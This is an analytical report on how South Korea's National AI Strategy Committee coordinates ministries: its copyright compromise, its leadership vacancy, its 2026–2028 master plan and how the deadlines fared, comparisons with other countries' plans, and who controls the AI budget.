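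The committee responded by inviting both sides to a two-hour open roundtable on 15 January, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds*. Talks between ministers followed. On 26 February, the day after the plenary adopted the master plan, the culture minister, the science minister and the committee's vice-chair, Im Moon-young, announced an agreement.

The culture ministry published a guide to "fair use", the rule in the existing Copyright Act that allows some uses of a work without permission. According to Asia Business Daily's *Commercial Crawling Also Allowed If Criteria Are Met*, the guide tells developers to weigh four things:

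- the purpose and character of the use
- the type of work and what it is for
- how much of the work they take
- the effect on the market for it

A commercial purpose doesn't by itself rule out fair use, and neither does collecting works with automated software.

The examples are less favourable to AI companies than those principles might suggest. A company that copies whole news articles to run a summary service infringes copyright, because readers no longer need to visit the newspaper. A company that trains a model on hundreds of digital textbooks to produce competing textbooks also infringes, even though it bought every copy. But a company may analyse films it has bought to study how criminals move, because nobody will watch the analysis instead of the film. Asia Business Daily's *AI News-Summary Services That Swallow Entire Articles Deemed 'Illegal'* gives these and other cases.

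Two months after the committee asked for a new law, the result was a guide to the existing one. The guide can't bind a court and doesn't include "use first, settle later". The three sides agreed to keep working on regulatory improvements, so a law could still follow. JoongAng had predicted that the recommendation would go through unchanged, but as of February it had not.

This doesn't show the committee prevailing over an objector. The recorded objections came from creators, who got much of what they wanted. The culture ministry may have shared their view, since it is responsible for their industries, but it never said so in public. A ministry in that position doesn't need to refuse, because it can let the creators object and then offer a guide as the compromise.

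The committee still deserves some credit. It put the question to two ministers with a deadline, and they reached an agreement. A guide with such detailed examples must have been in preparation before the final talks, but the committee may have sped it up. This is a respectable case of the fifth step on Metcalfe's scale, the search for agreement. The division of work afterwards was more ordinary, with each ministry taking jobs in its own field, much like the ministries in the German climate group. The culture ministry took on the guide and a new licence for public works, while the science ministry took on links to private data exchanges and a tax credit for companies that buy training data.

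### Four months without a head

The two people who ran Korean AI policy day to day left within a week of each other in 2026. Ha Jeong-woo, then the president's senior secretary for AI, resigned on 29 April, and Im followed on 6 May. Both stood for the governing Democratic Party in the by-elections of 3 June, and Im won a seat. The president's office didn't name successors until 30 August, when it appointed Ha as the committee's vice-chair and Lee Hae-min, a member of parliament and former Google employee, as AI secretary.

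Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, filled in as vice-chair. Bae's first official task was to review ministries' first-quarter work on the master plan, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee*. The science ministry had to carry out some of the plan's recommendations, so Bae was partly checking the ministry's own work.

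The arrangement was worse for settling disputes. If the health and science ministries had disagreed over hospital scans in July, Bae, the science minister, would have been in charge of finding a fair solution. Bae might have been fair, but a health minister would have had good reason not to count on that.

Much of the government's AI policy continued. The president pushed ahead with three "megaprojects", in semiconductors, AI data centres and AI for robots and other machines. The science ministry began work on the computing centre and on "AI for All", a programme to give every citizen access to AI services. In June the committee's global cooperation subcommittee set up a group of ministries to work on international AI governance.

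The committee's coordination work slowed. The council of chief AI officers had met four times by the end of May but did not meet again until 2 October, when Lee Hae-min chaired its fifth meeting. The committee held no plenary between 25 February and 6 November, although the vacancy explains only part of that gap. 박 also reported that people in industry and universities were worried about delays to policy and to projects abroad.

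Finding replacements seems to have been difficult. In June, 장 (2026), in *[단독] AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다*, named a manager at Amazon Web Services in Korea as the president's choice for AI secretary, but the appointment never happened. By August, people in the industry weren't even hearing rumours about candidates. A columnist, 유 (2026), in *'AI 3대 강국' 외치는데···사령탑은 언제 세울 건가*, found it odd that a government promising to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers had left its AI control tower without a head.

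The four-month vacancy is weak evidence that nobody needed the committee. The biggest projects did go ahead without its full-time head, and the president would presumably have filled the post faster if he had relied on the committee to settle disputes. But the government had planned most of those projects before the vacancy, and data centre projects last much longer than four months. The harm from a missing coordinator is also hard to see, because it consists of unsettled disputes and unchanged rules.

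The coordination didn't disappear, either. 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, reports that much of it fell to the science ministry. My best reading of the episode, if a report may be allowed one, would be a cautious one:

 ministries needed somebody to coordinate them, and for a few months one of the ministries could do it.

### Who coordinates now?

Press accounts of who does what have differed since the new appointments. On 30 August, 장 reported that the presidential office would coordinate the ministries, the committee would work on long-term strategy with industry and universities, and the science ministry would carry out the projects. At a press briefing the next day, Ha said the presidential office would handle long-term planning and monitor whether ministries implement policy (Jie, 2026, *Korea’s AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*).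 Three weeks later, *'정책통' 엄열·'실행력' 김경만…국가 AI 컨트롤타워 실무 투톱 구축* (김, 2026) described Ha as coordinating work across ministries, with Lee Hae-min supporting cooperation inside the government.

The versions give the same account of the science ministry, which runs the projects, but differ on coordination and monitoring, the two jobs the 2025 reform gave the committee. Ha claimed both jobs in an inaugural speech on 31 August, promising to settle issues between ministries and to check directly whether the plan led to real investment (안 (2026), in *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집*).

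Some overlap is harmless if the three people get on. It becomes a problem when a ministry doesn't like an answer. If the health ministry loses an argument at the committee, for example, it can go to the AI secretary, who sees the president more often. 장 mentions another risk, that several offices will review the same project and add steps to every decision.

Lee Hae-min at least seems to see the problem from the ministries' side. At the October meeting of the council of chief AI officers, Lee said that barriers between ministries slow good policies, and promised to do more than listen to each ministry's report (박, 2026, *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*). The council has also grown to include agencies headed by vice-ministers.

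The committee's staffing ties it closely to the science ministry. On 21 September the ministry seconded Kim Kyung-man, until then its head of AI policy, to lead the committee's support team. Kim knows well how government AI projects work and why they get stuck, having run some of the largest, including a contest among Korean companies for public support to build the country's own AI models.

But that experience could make Kim's new job awkward. Ha has said that both rounds of the model contest had shortcomings, and that experts from the committee and the science ministry would improve the judging (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요*). Kim must now help to fix a contest that Kim recently ran, and may later return to the ministry responsible for it. A seconded official can be honest about past mistakes, but it would be easier for someone with no ministry to return to.

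The contest could also show whether the committee has authority over ministries. The committee's vice-chair has publicly criticised a ministry's project and said what should change. If the science ministry changes its judging against its own wishes, that would be the first clear evidence of the committee's authority. If the two sides simply agree, which seems more likely, it will be another case of cooperation.

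### Critics wanted results

The committee marked its first anniversary on 8 September 2026 with a long list of achievements, which Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* covers by subcommittee. Many entries say the committee "supported" something, such as a computing system, a research centre, a medical AI strategy or a platform for citizens' complaints. That wording is natural for a coordinating committee, but "supported" can mean anything from writing a policy to attending a meeting about it.

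A few entries are more specific. The committee got incentives for building data centres outside the Seoul region into a special law on AI data centres, and had Korean-made AI chips included in one of the megaprojects. Its defence subcommittee built a catalogue of military data and expanded the defence ministry's AI organisation. Any of these could show real influence, but we can't tell because the list doesn't include what the ministries had planned before the committee got involved.

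Outside judgments of the first year were fairly positive about policy. At a roundtable in May, a panel of experts concluded that the government's AI policies and support programmes had prepared the country well, and asked the government to spread the benefits beyond large companies and memory chips, according to 박 (2026), in *[AI 정책 좌담회]중소·중견기업 AX 확대…AI 컨트롤타워 역할 재편해야*. The headline also called for a change in the control tower's role. The panel wasn't entirely independent, since it included the head of the committee's own security group and Lee Hae-min, who joined the presidential office three months later.

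Lee Seung-hyun, who teaches at Gachon University, was harsher. In 이 (2026), in *[시론] AI 3강 달성...새 AI 컨트롤타워가 해야 할 일*, Lee argued that the vacancy had come at the worst possible time, because the industry was moving from chatbots, which answer questions, to agents, which plan and carry out whole tasks, while Korea's strategy documents still assumed chatbots. As one example, Lee said the government had just renovated a website where people search for public data files, when it should have been preparing data that an agent can find and combine itself.

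The criticism is reasonable, but a full-time vice-chair might not have prevented the problem. The master plan runs to the end of 2028 and would have needed updating anyway.

Ha mostly accepted that the committee had to deliver more. At the anniversary event, Ha said that the first year had built the foundations and that the public should now feel the difference in things like tax and complaints procedures (박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*). The committee would organise itself around projects with a clear product rather than around subcommittees. In October, Ha also conceded that centrally planned policies don't always reach the regions (조 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI 대전환 성패는 지역이 좌우”*).

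These answers concern speed and delivery. But a committee that can't make a ministry act can only persuade it to move faster, and neither Ha nor most of the critics said much about what would happen if a ministry refused.

### The November meeting

Ha, not the president, presided over the committee's third plenary on 6 November, which about 60 people attended. The committee set up seven task forces, on subjects from cybersecurity to superintelligence, and gave them targets. According to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026), the superintelligence group must find ten additions to the master plan by June 2027. Another group must test at least ten combinations of Korean AI models and Korean chips, build three services with them and deploy those services in at least five places.

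The second target is better than the first because a service that doesn't work will be hard to hide from the five places trying to use it, while a group can always come up with ten additions to a plan. The committee still had to agree on staff, schedules and measures of success with the ministries, which gave the ministries another chance to soften the targets.

The plenary also approved a system for public bodies to find and use one another's data. Officials can also use it to request data that another body hasn't shared. The interior ministry had been running the system as a trial since September, and it already served 848 institutions, so the vote mainly endorsed something the ministry was doing anyway.

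The most ambitious item was a framework for AI legislation. Between the opening of the current parliament in 2024 and 19 October 2026, about 29 months, its members and the government introduced 477 bills that mention AI. The previous parliament received 170 in four years, so the monthly rate is now about 4.7 times as high. Some of these bills mention AI without regulating it. Even so, a company could easily become subject to several laws that define the same thing differently.

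The committee's answer is to amend before enacting. If the AI Basic Act or another existing law can deal with a problem, the ministry should change that law, or the detailed rules beneath it, and not write a new one. For businesses, ministries should clarify existing duties before adding more. The framework allows new laws in some cases:

- defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act doesn't cover
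- fields such as data centres, where a quick law would help the industry compete
- misuse of AI that threatens people's lives, safety or basic rights, if existing laws can't deal with it

Under the framework, a health ministry that wants to regulate AI diagnosis should look at amending the Medical Service Act, which it already administers, before proposing a Medical AI Act. That would suit the ministry, because it would stay in charge of the rules. The framework would also have counted against the "AI Special Act" on copyright that Park found in the committee's draft plan less than a year earlier.

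The exceptions cover laws the government already wanted, which makes the rule easier to accept. Parliament had passed the special law on data centres, which takes effect in March 2027, and the committee had promised to support a defence AI law.

Ha said the framework would set the direction for ministries to follow when they make or amend their laws, according to *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (조, 2026). *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026) describes it as a reference to consult before legislating. 김 reports that the committee will help ministries use it as a standard and check whether they do. None of the three sources mentions a penalty for a ministry that ignores it.

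The framework could still gain some force in practice. Government bills need the cabinet's approval before they go to parliament, and the president chairs the cabinet. If the president sent back a few bills for ignoring the framework, ministries would soon follow it. But members of parliament can also introduce bills, and a presidential committee can't stop them, so a ministry that wants a new AI law can look for a member willing to introduce it.

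## What does a three-year master plan oblige ministries to do?

South Korea's master plan for 2026 to 2028 contains 326 policy recommendations that each ministry "must implement", according to the National AI Strategy Committee's summary. In practice the obligation is weaker, because a ministry faces no penalty for missing a deadline and many of the recommendations require only another plan.

### How the committee made the plan

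The committee settled the plan's direction at its launch on 8 September 2025. Its subcommittees and task forces had a draft ready in November, after about a hundred meetings and a two-day debate.

On 15 December the committee published the draft, which then had 98 tasks, and invited comments until 4 January. Im Moon-young, vice-chair at the time, said that the plan set a deadline for each task because speed mattered most. Im also called many of the tasks a "funnel strategy", meaning that ministries had to consult one another on a specific issue within a set time, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Announces AI Action Plan on 100th Day*. On 30 December the committee briefed 330 institutions and organisations.

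The committee presented the plan to the cabinet on 10 February 2026, filled in some details and adopted the final version on 25 February, according to Lee in Digital Today. One late change was to mention the appointment of a national chief data officer, whom the cabinet had named on 10 February.

Ministries could ask for softer wording at several of these stages, but it's hard to tell from the finished text how often they did. Outsiders may have had some effect too. Creators attacked the "use first, settle later" copyright proposal in January, and the adopted summary limits it to works that have no market and whose owners haven't refused. The guide that the culture ministry announced the next day didn't include even this limited version.

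### What is in it

The plan has three levels above the individual recommendation: 3 policy pillars, 12 strategic areas and 99 tasks.

| Policy pillar | Strategic areas |
|---|---|
| An ecosystem for AI innovation | Computing, data and security (the "AI highway"); next-generation technology; talent; AI models; regulation |
| AI across the whole country | Industry; public services; regions; culture; defence |
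| A global "AI basic society" | Welfare, work and education at home; cooperation abroad |

The "AI highway" area has 11 tasks, ranging from buying advanced chips to legalising the work of friendly hackers, while the next-generation technology area has three. Each task opens with about a page on why the government should act, followed by an average of slightly more than three recommendations.

The committee also counted how many recommendations each body has to carry out.

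| Body responsible | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Science ministry | 121 |
| Education ministry | 32 |
| Industry ministry | 31 |
| Interior ministry | 25 |
| Defence ministry | 23 |
| Health and welfare ministry | 17 |
| Ministry for small businesses | 12 |
| Land ministry | 11 |
| National Intelligence Service | 10 |
| National AI Strategy Committee | 9 |
| Others | 35 |

The science ministry receives 37% of the plan's recommendations, nearly four times as many as any other body. By law it also drafts the plan, so it drafts these recommendations for itself. Some were probably already in its work programme, and it didn't need a central coordinating body to make it carry them out.

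The count doesn't show how much of the work is shared, though. The science ministry has to cooperate with the ministries for climate, land, culture and oceans, among others, on the national plan on data centres, but only the science ministry has the deadline. If the climate ministry is slow to find the electricity, the science ministry will miss that deadline, and it has no power to hurry the climate ministry.

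### What a recommendation asks for

The task on medical training data shows how little a ministry may have to do. It has four recommendations:

- The health ministry works out how to let developers of Korean AI models use its platform for medical data, by March 2026.
- The science ministry works out how to connect that platform to a planned national data platform, by March 2026.
- The health ministry works out how to obtain data from several hospitals and combine it with public data, including a plan for legislation, by June 2026.
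- The defence ministry plans how to combine and use the armed forces' medical data, with a trial project, by June 2026.

All four require a plan, so the three ministries could meet every deadline by writing documents, without any hospital releasing a chest scan. The task still matters, because someone has to work out how to protect patients before hospitals release the scans.

Other recommendations require more than writing a document. For example, the science ministry has to obtain at least 50,000 advanced AI chips by the end of 2028.

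The committee seems to have known that a recommendation wouldn't always be enough to bind every ministry. Korea has about 200 data platforms, and a central service is supposed to connect them. According to the plan, many ministries have no duty to connect theirs and no budget for it, so the committee recommended that the science ministry propose a law by June 2026 to make the connections compulsory.

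A reference note at the back of the plan goes further. Using British practice on AI in government as a model, it proposes that a ministry refusing to join an AI project explain its reasons in writing. It also proposes that help given to other ministries count for 20% of a performance assessment. Both ideas would make it harder for ministries to resist quietly, and the written reasons would create the record of objections that has been missing so far. But proposals in a note are much weaker than a recommendation that names a ministry and sets a date.

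### Most of the deadlines fall in the first year

| Deadline | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | 81 | 24.8% |
| April to December 2026 | 185 | 56.7% |
| 2027 or later | 60 | 18.4% |

Ministries therefore have to complete 266 of the 326 recommendations, about 82%, in the first of the plan's three years. That is an average of more than 66 a quarter in 2026. If they spread the other 60 evenly over 2027 and 2028, they would complete seven or eight a quarter.

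These figures are rough because many recommendations have more than one date and a few have none. The one on advanced chips, for example, has a deadline in March 2026 for a plan to use them and another at the end of 2028 for the chips themselves. The recommendation that the intelligence service work more closely with its foreign counterparts on AI threats has no date. The three groups add up to exactly 326, so each recommendation is counted once, but the summary doesn't explain how the committee sorted these cases.

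The committee adopted the plan on 25 February, so ministries had 34 days to carry out the 81 recommendations in the first group. They had seen the draft in December, but even 15 weeks is a short time to write a national strategy from nothing, so much of this work must have been under way already.

In at least two cases the work was practically finished. The committee had given itself until the end of March to write the roadmap for reporting security flaws, and had given the science ministry the same deadline for K-Moonshot, a strategy for using AI in scientific research. It approved both at the meeting that adopted the plan, so these deadlines can't have had much effect.

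An early deadline can still be useful. It can stop a ministry from putting off an awkward job, and a government that wants new chips in 2028 has to order them well before then. Planning in the first year and building in the next two also makes sense.

The master plan sets few dates by which anything must be built. Those dates will be in the plans that ministries write in 2026, and each ministry will have some freedom to choose its own. A health ministry that writes an unambitious plan for hospital data by June 2026 will have met its deadline, and can then meet the easy targets it set for itself. From 2027 the committee will have to follow many ministry plans to track progress.

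Some of the most important results are also due after the plan ends. By March 2026, the industry ministry has to write a plan to raise Korea's share of the world market for system chips, which process data rather than store it, from about 3% to at least 10% by 2030. 2030 is also the target year for buying Korean-made AI chips in quantity and for leading the world in "physical AI", which covers robots and other machines. A later committee, perhaps under a later president, will have to answer for these targets.

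### What happened to three recommendations

#### Chiefs for data and technology

The committee had given itself until the end of June 2026 to produce an overall plan for dividing work among a chief technology officer, the chief data officer and the chief AI officer.

The government needed such a plan. Until February 2026, the president's AI secretary was also the national chief data officer, and each ministry's chief AI officer was also its chief data officer. No law gave them the powers for the data role. According to a note in the plan, the arrangement was a stopgap, and managing data and managing AI take different skills.

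On 8 September, ten weeks after the deadline, the committee was still describing the subject as future work. 박 (2026) reports in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다* that its data subcommittee would "flesh out" how to link national policies on AI, data and technology. This suggests that the overall plan was late. The committee may have finished it and been moving on to the details, but then the plan would probably appear among the year's achievements, and 박 doesn't list it among the main ones.

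The delay, if there was one, has an obvious excuse. The committee had no full-time head when the deadline passed.

#### The bills that were to follow

The next two steps depend on that overall plan. The science, interior and industry ministries and the national data agency had until the end of September to decide how to put it into practice. They then have until the end of December to send parliament a government bill amending the relevant laws.

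Those laws cover public data, the use of data in administration, and the data industry. The committee also wanted a law to define the technology chief's role as the central coordinator of AI and data in government. Until parliament passes such a law, the science ministry is supposed to run a temporary system for the technology chief under a presidential decree.

The schedule leaves three months for each step, which is tight even if nobody is late. If the committee was still working on the overall plan in September, the ministries had no finished plan to implement. They could have drafted amendments anyway, but only by guessing how the committee would divide the work. As of early December, the deadline hasn't passed. A bill would still need the cabinet's approval before reaching parliament, so it looks likely to arrive in 2027.

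A weakness of plans with many linked deadlines is that a ministry can miss the last one and fairly blame whoever missed the one before, which in this case would be the committee.

#### The superintelligence institute

The science ministry had until June 2026 to plan a "national superintelligence institute" and has until the end of December to open it. The institute would work on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most subjects) and on other technology that could change which countries lead in AI. The committee argued that Korean researchers were working on this in small, separate groups and that the country needed one independent institute with long-term funding. The science ministry had to agree the details with the budget ministry, including money, top researchers and any changes to the law.

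The schedule was ambitious, allowing ten months from the adoption of the plan to the opening of the institute. On 16 July the ministry presented its priorities for the second half of the year to the president. *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다* (정, 2026) describes a long list that includes a free chatbot for every citizen, a Korean quantum computer, small nuclear reactors and a nuclear-powered ship, but not the institute.

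A newspaper article can leave things out, so the omission doesn't prove that the ministry had dropped the idea. But a ministry planning to open a national institute within six months would normally want the president to hear about it. The superintelligence task force that the committee set up in November could help prepare an institute, but it's much smaller than one.

The ministry could still formally meet the deadline by appointing a director and renting an office. I wouldn't count that as delivery, and presumably neither would the researchers the institute is meant to attract.

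### Two recommendations that went better

The K-Moonshot strategy aims to use AI on 12 national missions in eight areas, including new medicines, energy and semiconductors, by 2035. Ministers responsible for science approved a detailed roadmap at a meeting in September. On 10 November the science ministry held a seminar on carrying it out and promised standardised data and more computing power, according to 송 (2026), in *과기정통부, 'K문샷 정책 세미나' 개최…“AI 활용 제도·인프라 전폭 지원”*.

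The plan also gave the privacy commission until the end of 2026 to pursue a legal change letting developers train AI on personal data without pseudonymising it. Parliament passed the amendment in August, before the deadline, and it could matter a great deal to the company with the chest scans.

In both cases one body led the work and had good reason to want the result. The science ministry gets a large research programme from K-Moonshot, and the amendment gives the privacy commission a new power. The slower recommendations needed either agreement among several offices on who does what or the budget ministry's help to create something expensive. Five cases out of 326 are too few to prove a pattern, but they are consistent with the plan helping ministries do what they already want and having less effect when they disagree.

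### Nobody seems to have published a completion rate

The committee reviewed progress on all 99 tasks for its first anniversary in September 2026. 이데일리's editorial *AI 99개 과제, 진짜 중요한 건 현장에서의 변화다* (2026) responded that change on the ground mattered most. 안, who covered the anniversary event, reported plans to keep improving the master plan but gave no figure for how many recommendations ministries had completed. Neither the committee nor any outside body appears to have released one.

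The committee should be able to produce such a figure, because every recommendation has a responsible body, most have a date, and Bae has already reviewed the ministries' first-quarter work. Even a simple public table of the 81 recommendations due by March, with a link to each finished document, would be useful.

A percentage alone would be less useful, because it would depend on what counts as finished. Suppose the health ministry has written an internal paper on obtaining data from hospitals. It has met the deadline if the committee counts any document, but may have missed it if only published documents count. If the committee counts hospitals that share their data, the ministry has hardly started.

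The committee and the science ministry are together responsible for 130 recommendations, 40% of the plan. They may well judge their own progress honestly, but a good score would be more convincing from the state auditor or parliament, neither of which has to carry out the recommendations.

### How often other governments renew their plans

| Country | Who adopts the plan | How often |
|---|---|---|
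| South Korea | The committee chaired by the president | Every three years |
| Japan | The cabinet | As needed, and every year for now |
| United States | A committee of federal agencies | At least every three years |
| Italy | A committee of ministers | At least every two years |

Japan's cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, under an AI law passed that year. About six months later, the Cabinet Office had a draft of the second plan, *人工知能基本計画（素案）* (2026). The draft provides for revision whenever necessary and, "for the time being", every year.

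The draft names the ministries responsible for each measure and marks the lead ministry with a double circle. Unlike Korea's plan, it gives hardly any measures a deadline. Instead, the government's AI headquarters, which the prime minister leads, would choose benchmarks, monitor progress against them and consult a panel of experts. This arrangement gives ministries more room to adapt, but also makes it harder for an outsider to show that one of them is late.

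In section 9413 of *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, Congress gave a committee of federal agencies two years from 1 January 2021 to write a strategic plan for AI, and required it to update the plan at least every three years. The plan is narrower than Korea's because it covers research, education, data, computing and the ethical and safety questions around them, but not the use of AI across the whole economy.

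The American law has two features that Korea could usefully adopt. It requires the plan to include metrics for evaluating the agencies, and it creates a separate advisory committee with members from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories. The committee advises the president on progress against those metrics and on whether the plan is working. The agencies must also report their spending to Congress every year. The section includes no penalty for a late update, so this system too depends on somebody noticing the delay.

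Italy's AI law, Law No. 132 of 2025, requires a committee of ministers to approve the national AI strategy at least every two years. Like the American rule, it sets only a maximum interval between approvals.

### Is three years too long?

The defence section of the Korean plan contains a good argument against three-year plans. The committee estimates that AI goes through a development cycle every three to six months, and complains that the military takes more than ten years to acquire a traditional weapon. By that estimate, AI will go through six to twelve cycles during the master plan's three years.

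Events in 2026 support the point. Japanese officials attributed their early revision to the rapid spread of AI agents and to new risks such as cyberattacks that AI conducts on its own. 박 (2026), in *국가인공지능'성과'위원회*, noted how quickly American and Chinese developers had moved in the months when Korea's top AI posts were empty, citing Anthropic's Mythos and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A plan from February 2026 couldn't have accounted for either model.

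A slower planning cycle suits projects that take years, such as building a data centre or developing a new school curriculum. A new national strategy every year could disrupt them. A slower cycle also leaves officials more time to carry out the plan. The Korean committee adopted its plan 170 days after its launch. A yearly revision should take much less work, but if it took even half as long, officials would spend nearly a quarter of every year on it.

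The more serious risk is that frequent revision lets ministries avoid accountability for missed targets. If the science ministry hasn't opened the superintelligence institute by December, it could use a new plan in January to move the date to 2028, or to replace the institute with a "research network" and report that the network is on schedule. Nobody could compare promises with results if the promises kept changing, whereas a fixed plan at least keeps the original date on record.

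Korea's government is already revising its AI priorities as it goes along, but it has no regular date for deciding what to drop. The committee can change its plan between cycles, although anything more than a minor change needs a vote, and it has promised to keep improving the text. The president has also added priorities outside the plan. By July the science ministry was putting the three megaprojects first, including giant data centres that form part of about 550 trillion won of planned private investment. Ha now promises to check on these as well as on the master plan.

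A yearly revision seems better for AI, provided that the government keeps track of the old targets. Each new version would list every recommendation from the previous one as finished, late, changed or abandoned, with a reason. Korea is well placed to do this because its recommendations already have names and dates, which Japan's measures mostly lack. The superintelligence task force could begin with its ten additions in June 2027 by reporting what has happened to the institute.

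## Who controls the AI budget?

South Korea's budget ministry and its parliament, the National Assembly, control the government's AI budget, and the science ministry spends more than half of it. The National AI Strategy Committee advises on parts of the budget but can't grant, move or withhold money.

Money is a hard test of authority because a ministry can accept a plan and then fund something else. Without refusing anything, the health ministry could agree to open up chest scans, write the document that the AI Basic Act requires, and then ask for money for hospital robots.

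A shortage of money can also limit the help that willing ministries give. At the National AI Strategy Committee's plenary on 6 November 2026, the health minister asked for guidance on which data to combine for which problem. The interior ministry replied that one of its departments already gave this kind of help, but that its budget limited how much it could give.

### From a ministry's request to the Assembly's vote

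The Korean budget covers a calendar year, and ministries send their requests to the Ministry of Planning and Budget by the end of the previous May. The committee can best influence these requests before that date. On 14 May 2026, its steering committee reviewed the results of its "planning support" for new AI research projects in the 2027 budget, according to Digital Today. Advice at this stage can be very useful because a ministry can drop a weak project before having to defend it in June, though ministries can presumably decline the support.

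An office in the science ministry then reviews research spending separately. For 2027 the office brought in 166 outside experts to check whether projects from 32 ministries and agencies were necessary, the right size and different from one another. For the first time, it also used an AI system to look for overlaps, according to The Asia Business Daily's *R&D Budget Overhaul Begins*. The budget ministry normally has to build the results into its own proposal, so this review has the legal force that the committee's advice lacks. A health official who wants money for medical AI research therefore has more reason to please the science ministry than the committee.

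The budget ministry decides on everything else and puts the whole proposal together. For 2027 the government reconsidered every project from scratch and ended about 2,100, more than a tenth of the total, which saved 38.6 trillion won, according to 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산안]총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*. 김 doesn't say how many were AI projects or mention the committee.

Politicians set the main priorities while this work goes on. 현 (2026), in *[단독] 2027년 800조 초슈퍼 예산 예고… AI·청년·기후대응 집중 전망*, reported that the budget authorities were already building the 2027 proposal around AI in June. On 25 August the governing party and the government agreed on five priorities, with AI and the president's three megaprojects first (정 (2026), in *당정, 내년 800조원대 슈퍼예산…“3대 메가·AI 집중 투자*). The cabinet approved the proposal a week later.

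The National Assembly votes last, with a legal deadline of 2 December. It can cut any item, but under the constitution it needs the government's consent to increase an item or add a new one. In 2026 it met the deadline after cutting 6.2 trillion won and adding 10.3 trillion, which brought total spending to 825 trillion, according to *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026).

Parliament also limited how much the government can change spending from a new "Future Fund" after the vote. The budget creates the fund from extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. The government wanted the power to change up to 30% of the fund's spending without asking parliament, but the final deal allows 20%, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026).

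### Does anyone have to follow the committee's advice?

The committee votes on investment strategy, which can steer ministries towards chips or hospital data. The ministries still have to request the money, the budget ministry has to include it, and parliament has to approve it. ITIF therefore overstates the committee's power when it says the AI Basic Act gives the committee authority "to allocate resources across government AI programs". ITIF describes the subcommittees' role more modestly, as "reviewing and aligning" the AI budget.

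An exchange at the November plenary supports the weaker reading. Cho Joon-hee, who heads the Korean AI and software industry association, pointed out that some of the committee's new task forces would report in March 2027, after parliament had settled that year's budget. "The budget is fixed early every year, and the plans follow," said Cho, who wanted the committee to work out with the budget authorities whether the task forces would use ministries' existing money or need a supplementary budget.

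Ha Jeong-woo, the committee's vice-chair, answered that the committee would help link the task forces to projects and budgets that ministries already had. He said new projects and new money were something to discuss in the longer term. He did not promise the task forces any resources, which suggests that the committee cannot allocate them.

### How large is the AI budget?

Several figures are in circulation, and they don't all measure the same thing.

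| Budget year | Trillion won | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.3 | Government AI budget |
| 2026 | 10.1 | Government AI budget, as reported in September 2025 |
| 2026 | 9.9 | 741 AI projects in 41 ministries, as published in March 2026 |
| 2027 proposal | About 16.5 | Government AI budget, calculated from the science ministry's share |
| 2027 proposal | 9.4 | Science ministry's AI budget |
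| 2027 proposal | 21.3 | The three megaprojects, including semiconductors |

The first two figures come from ITIF and show a threefold rise, but the real increase may have been smaller. If the 3.3 trillion won leaves out the extra 1.8 trillion that the government requested in April 2025, the AI budget roughly doubled.

Digital Today reports that the committee published the 9.9 trillion figure, but doesn't explain why it differs from 10.1 trillion. The gap could come from cuts parliament made when it voted on the 2026 budget between the two dates, or from a different way of counting.

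서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, put the science ministry's 2027 AI budget at 9.42 trillion won, or 57% of the government's total AI budget, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding*, reported a 67% increase in AI funding, which gives the same total if funding started at 9.9 trillion won.

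The 21.3 trillion won pays for all three megaprojects, including semiconductors, not just AI, according to *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026). *Lee pitches future-oriented fund as he seeks parliamentary support for record-high budget* (Yi, 2026) summarizes the president's November speech to parliament and describes the same sum as being for "AI and three megaprojects".

Parliament seems to have left the science ministry's AI budget largely unchanged. The day after the vote, 김 (2026) still put it at 9.4 trillion won (*AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*). 김 also reported that people in industry and universities wanted the government to buy Korean AI as well as fund its development.

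### Did the committee shape these totals?

The committee can't have set the total AI budget for 2026, because the government had to send the budget to parliament by 3 September 2025 and the committee launched five days later. Its subcommittees could review the 10.1 trillion won and suggest changes, but the first draft of the master plan wasn't ready until November, a few weeks before parliament voted on the budget.

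The committee had a better chance with the 2027 budget. *과기정통부 역대 최대 규모 2027년 예산안 발표* (김, 2026) describes it as effectively the first budget that the present government led from the start. The committee had adopted the master plan in February, three months before the ministries' budget requests were due, and had helped plan new research projects.

The timing was also bad because the committee had no full-time head for four months, from when ministries were finishing their budget requests until two days before the cabinet approved the budget. During those months, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and acting vice-chair, was in charge of using whatever influence the committee had, and Bae's ministry had the largest AI budget.

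The largest increases went to the science ministry, whose AI budget grew by 84.3% to about 5.1 trillion won in 2026. If the ministry and whole-government figures are on the same basis, the ministry received about two-thirds of the government's 6.6 trillion won increase.

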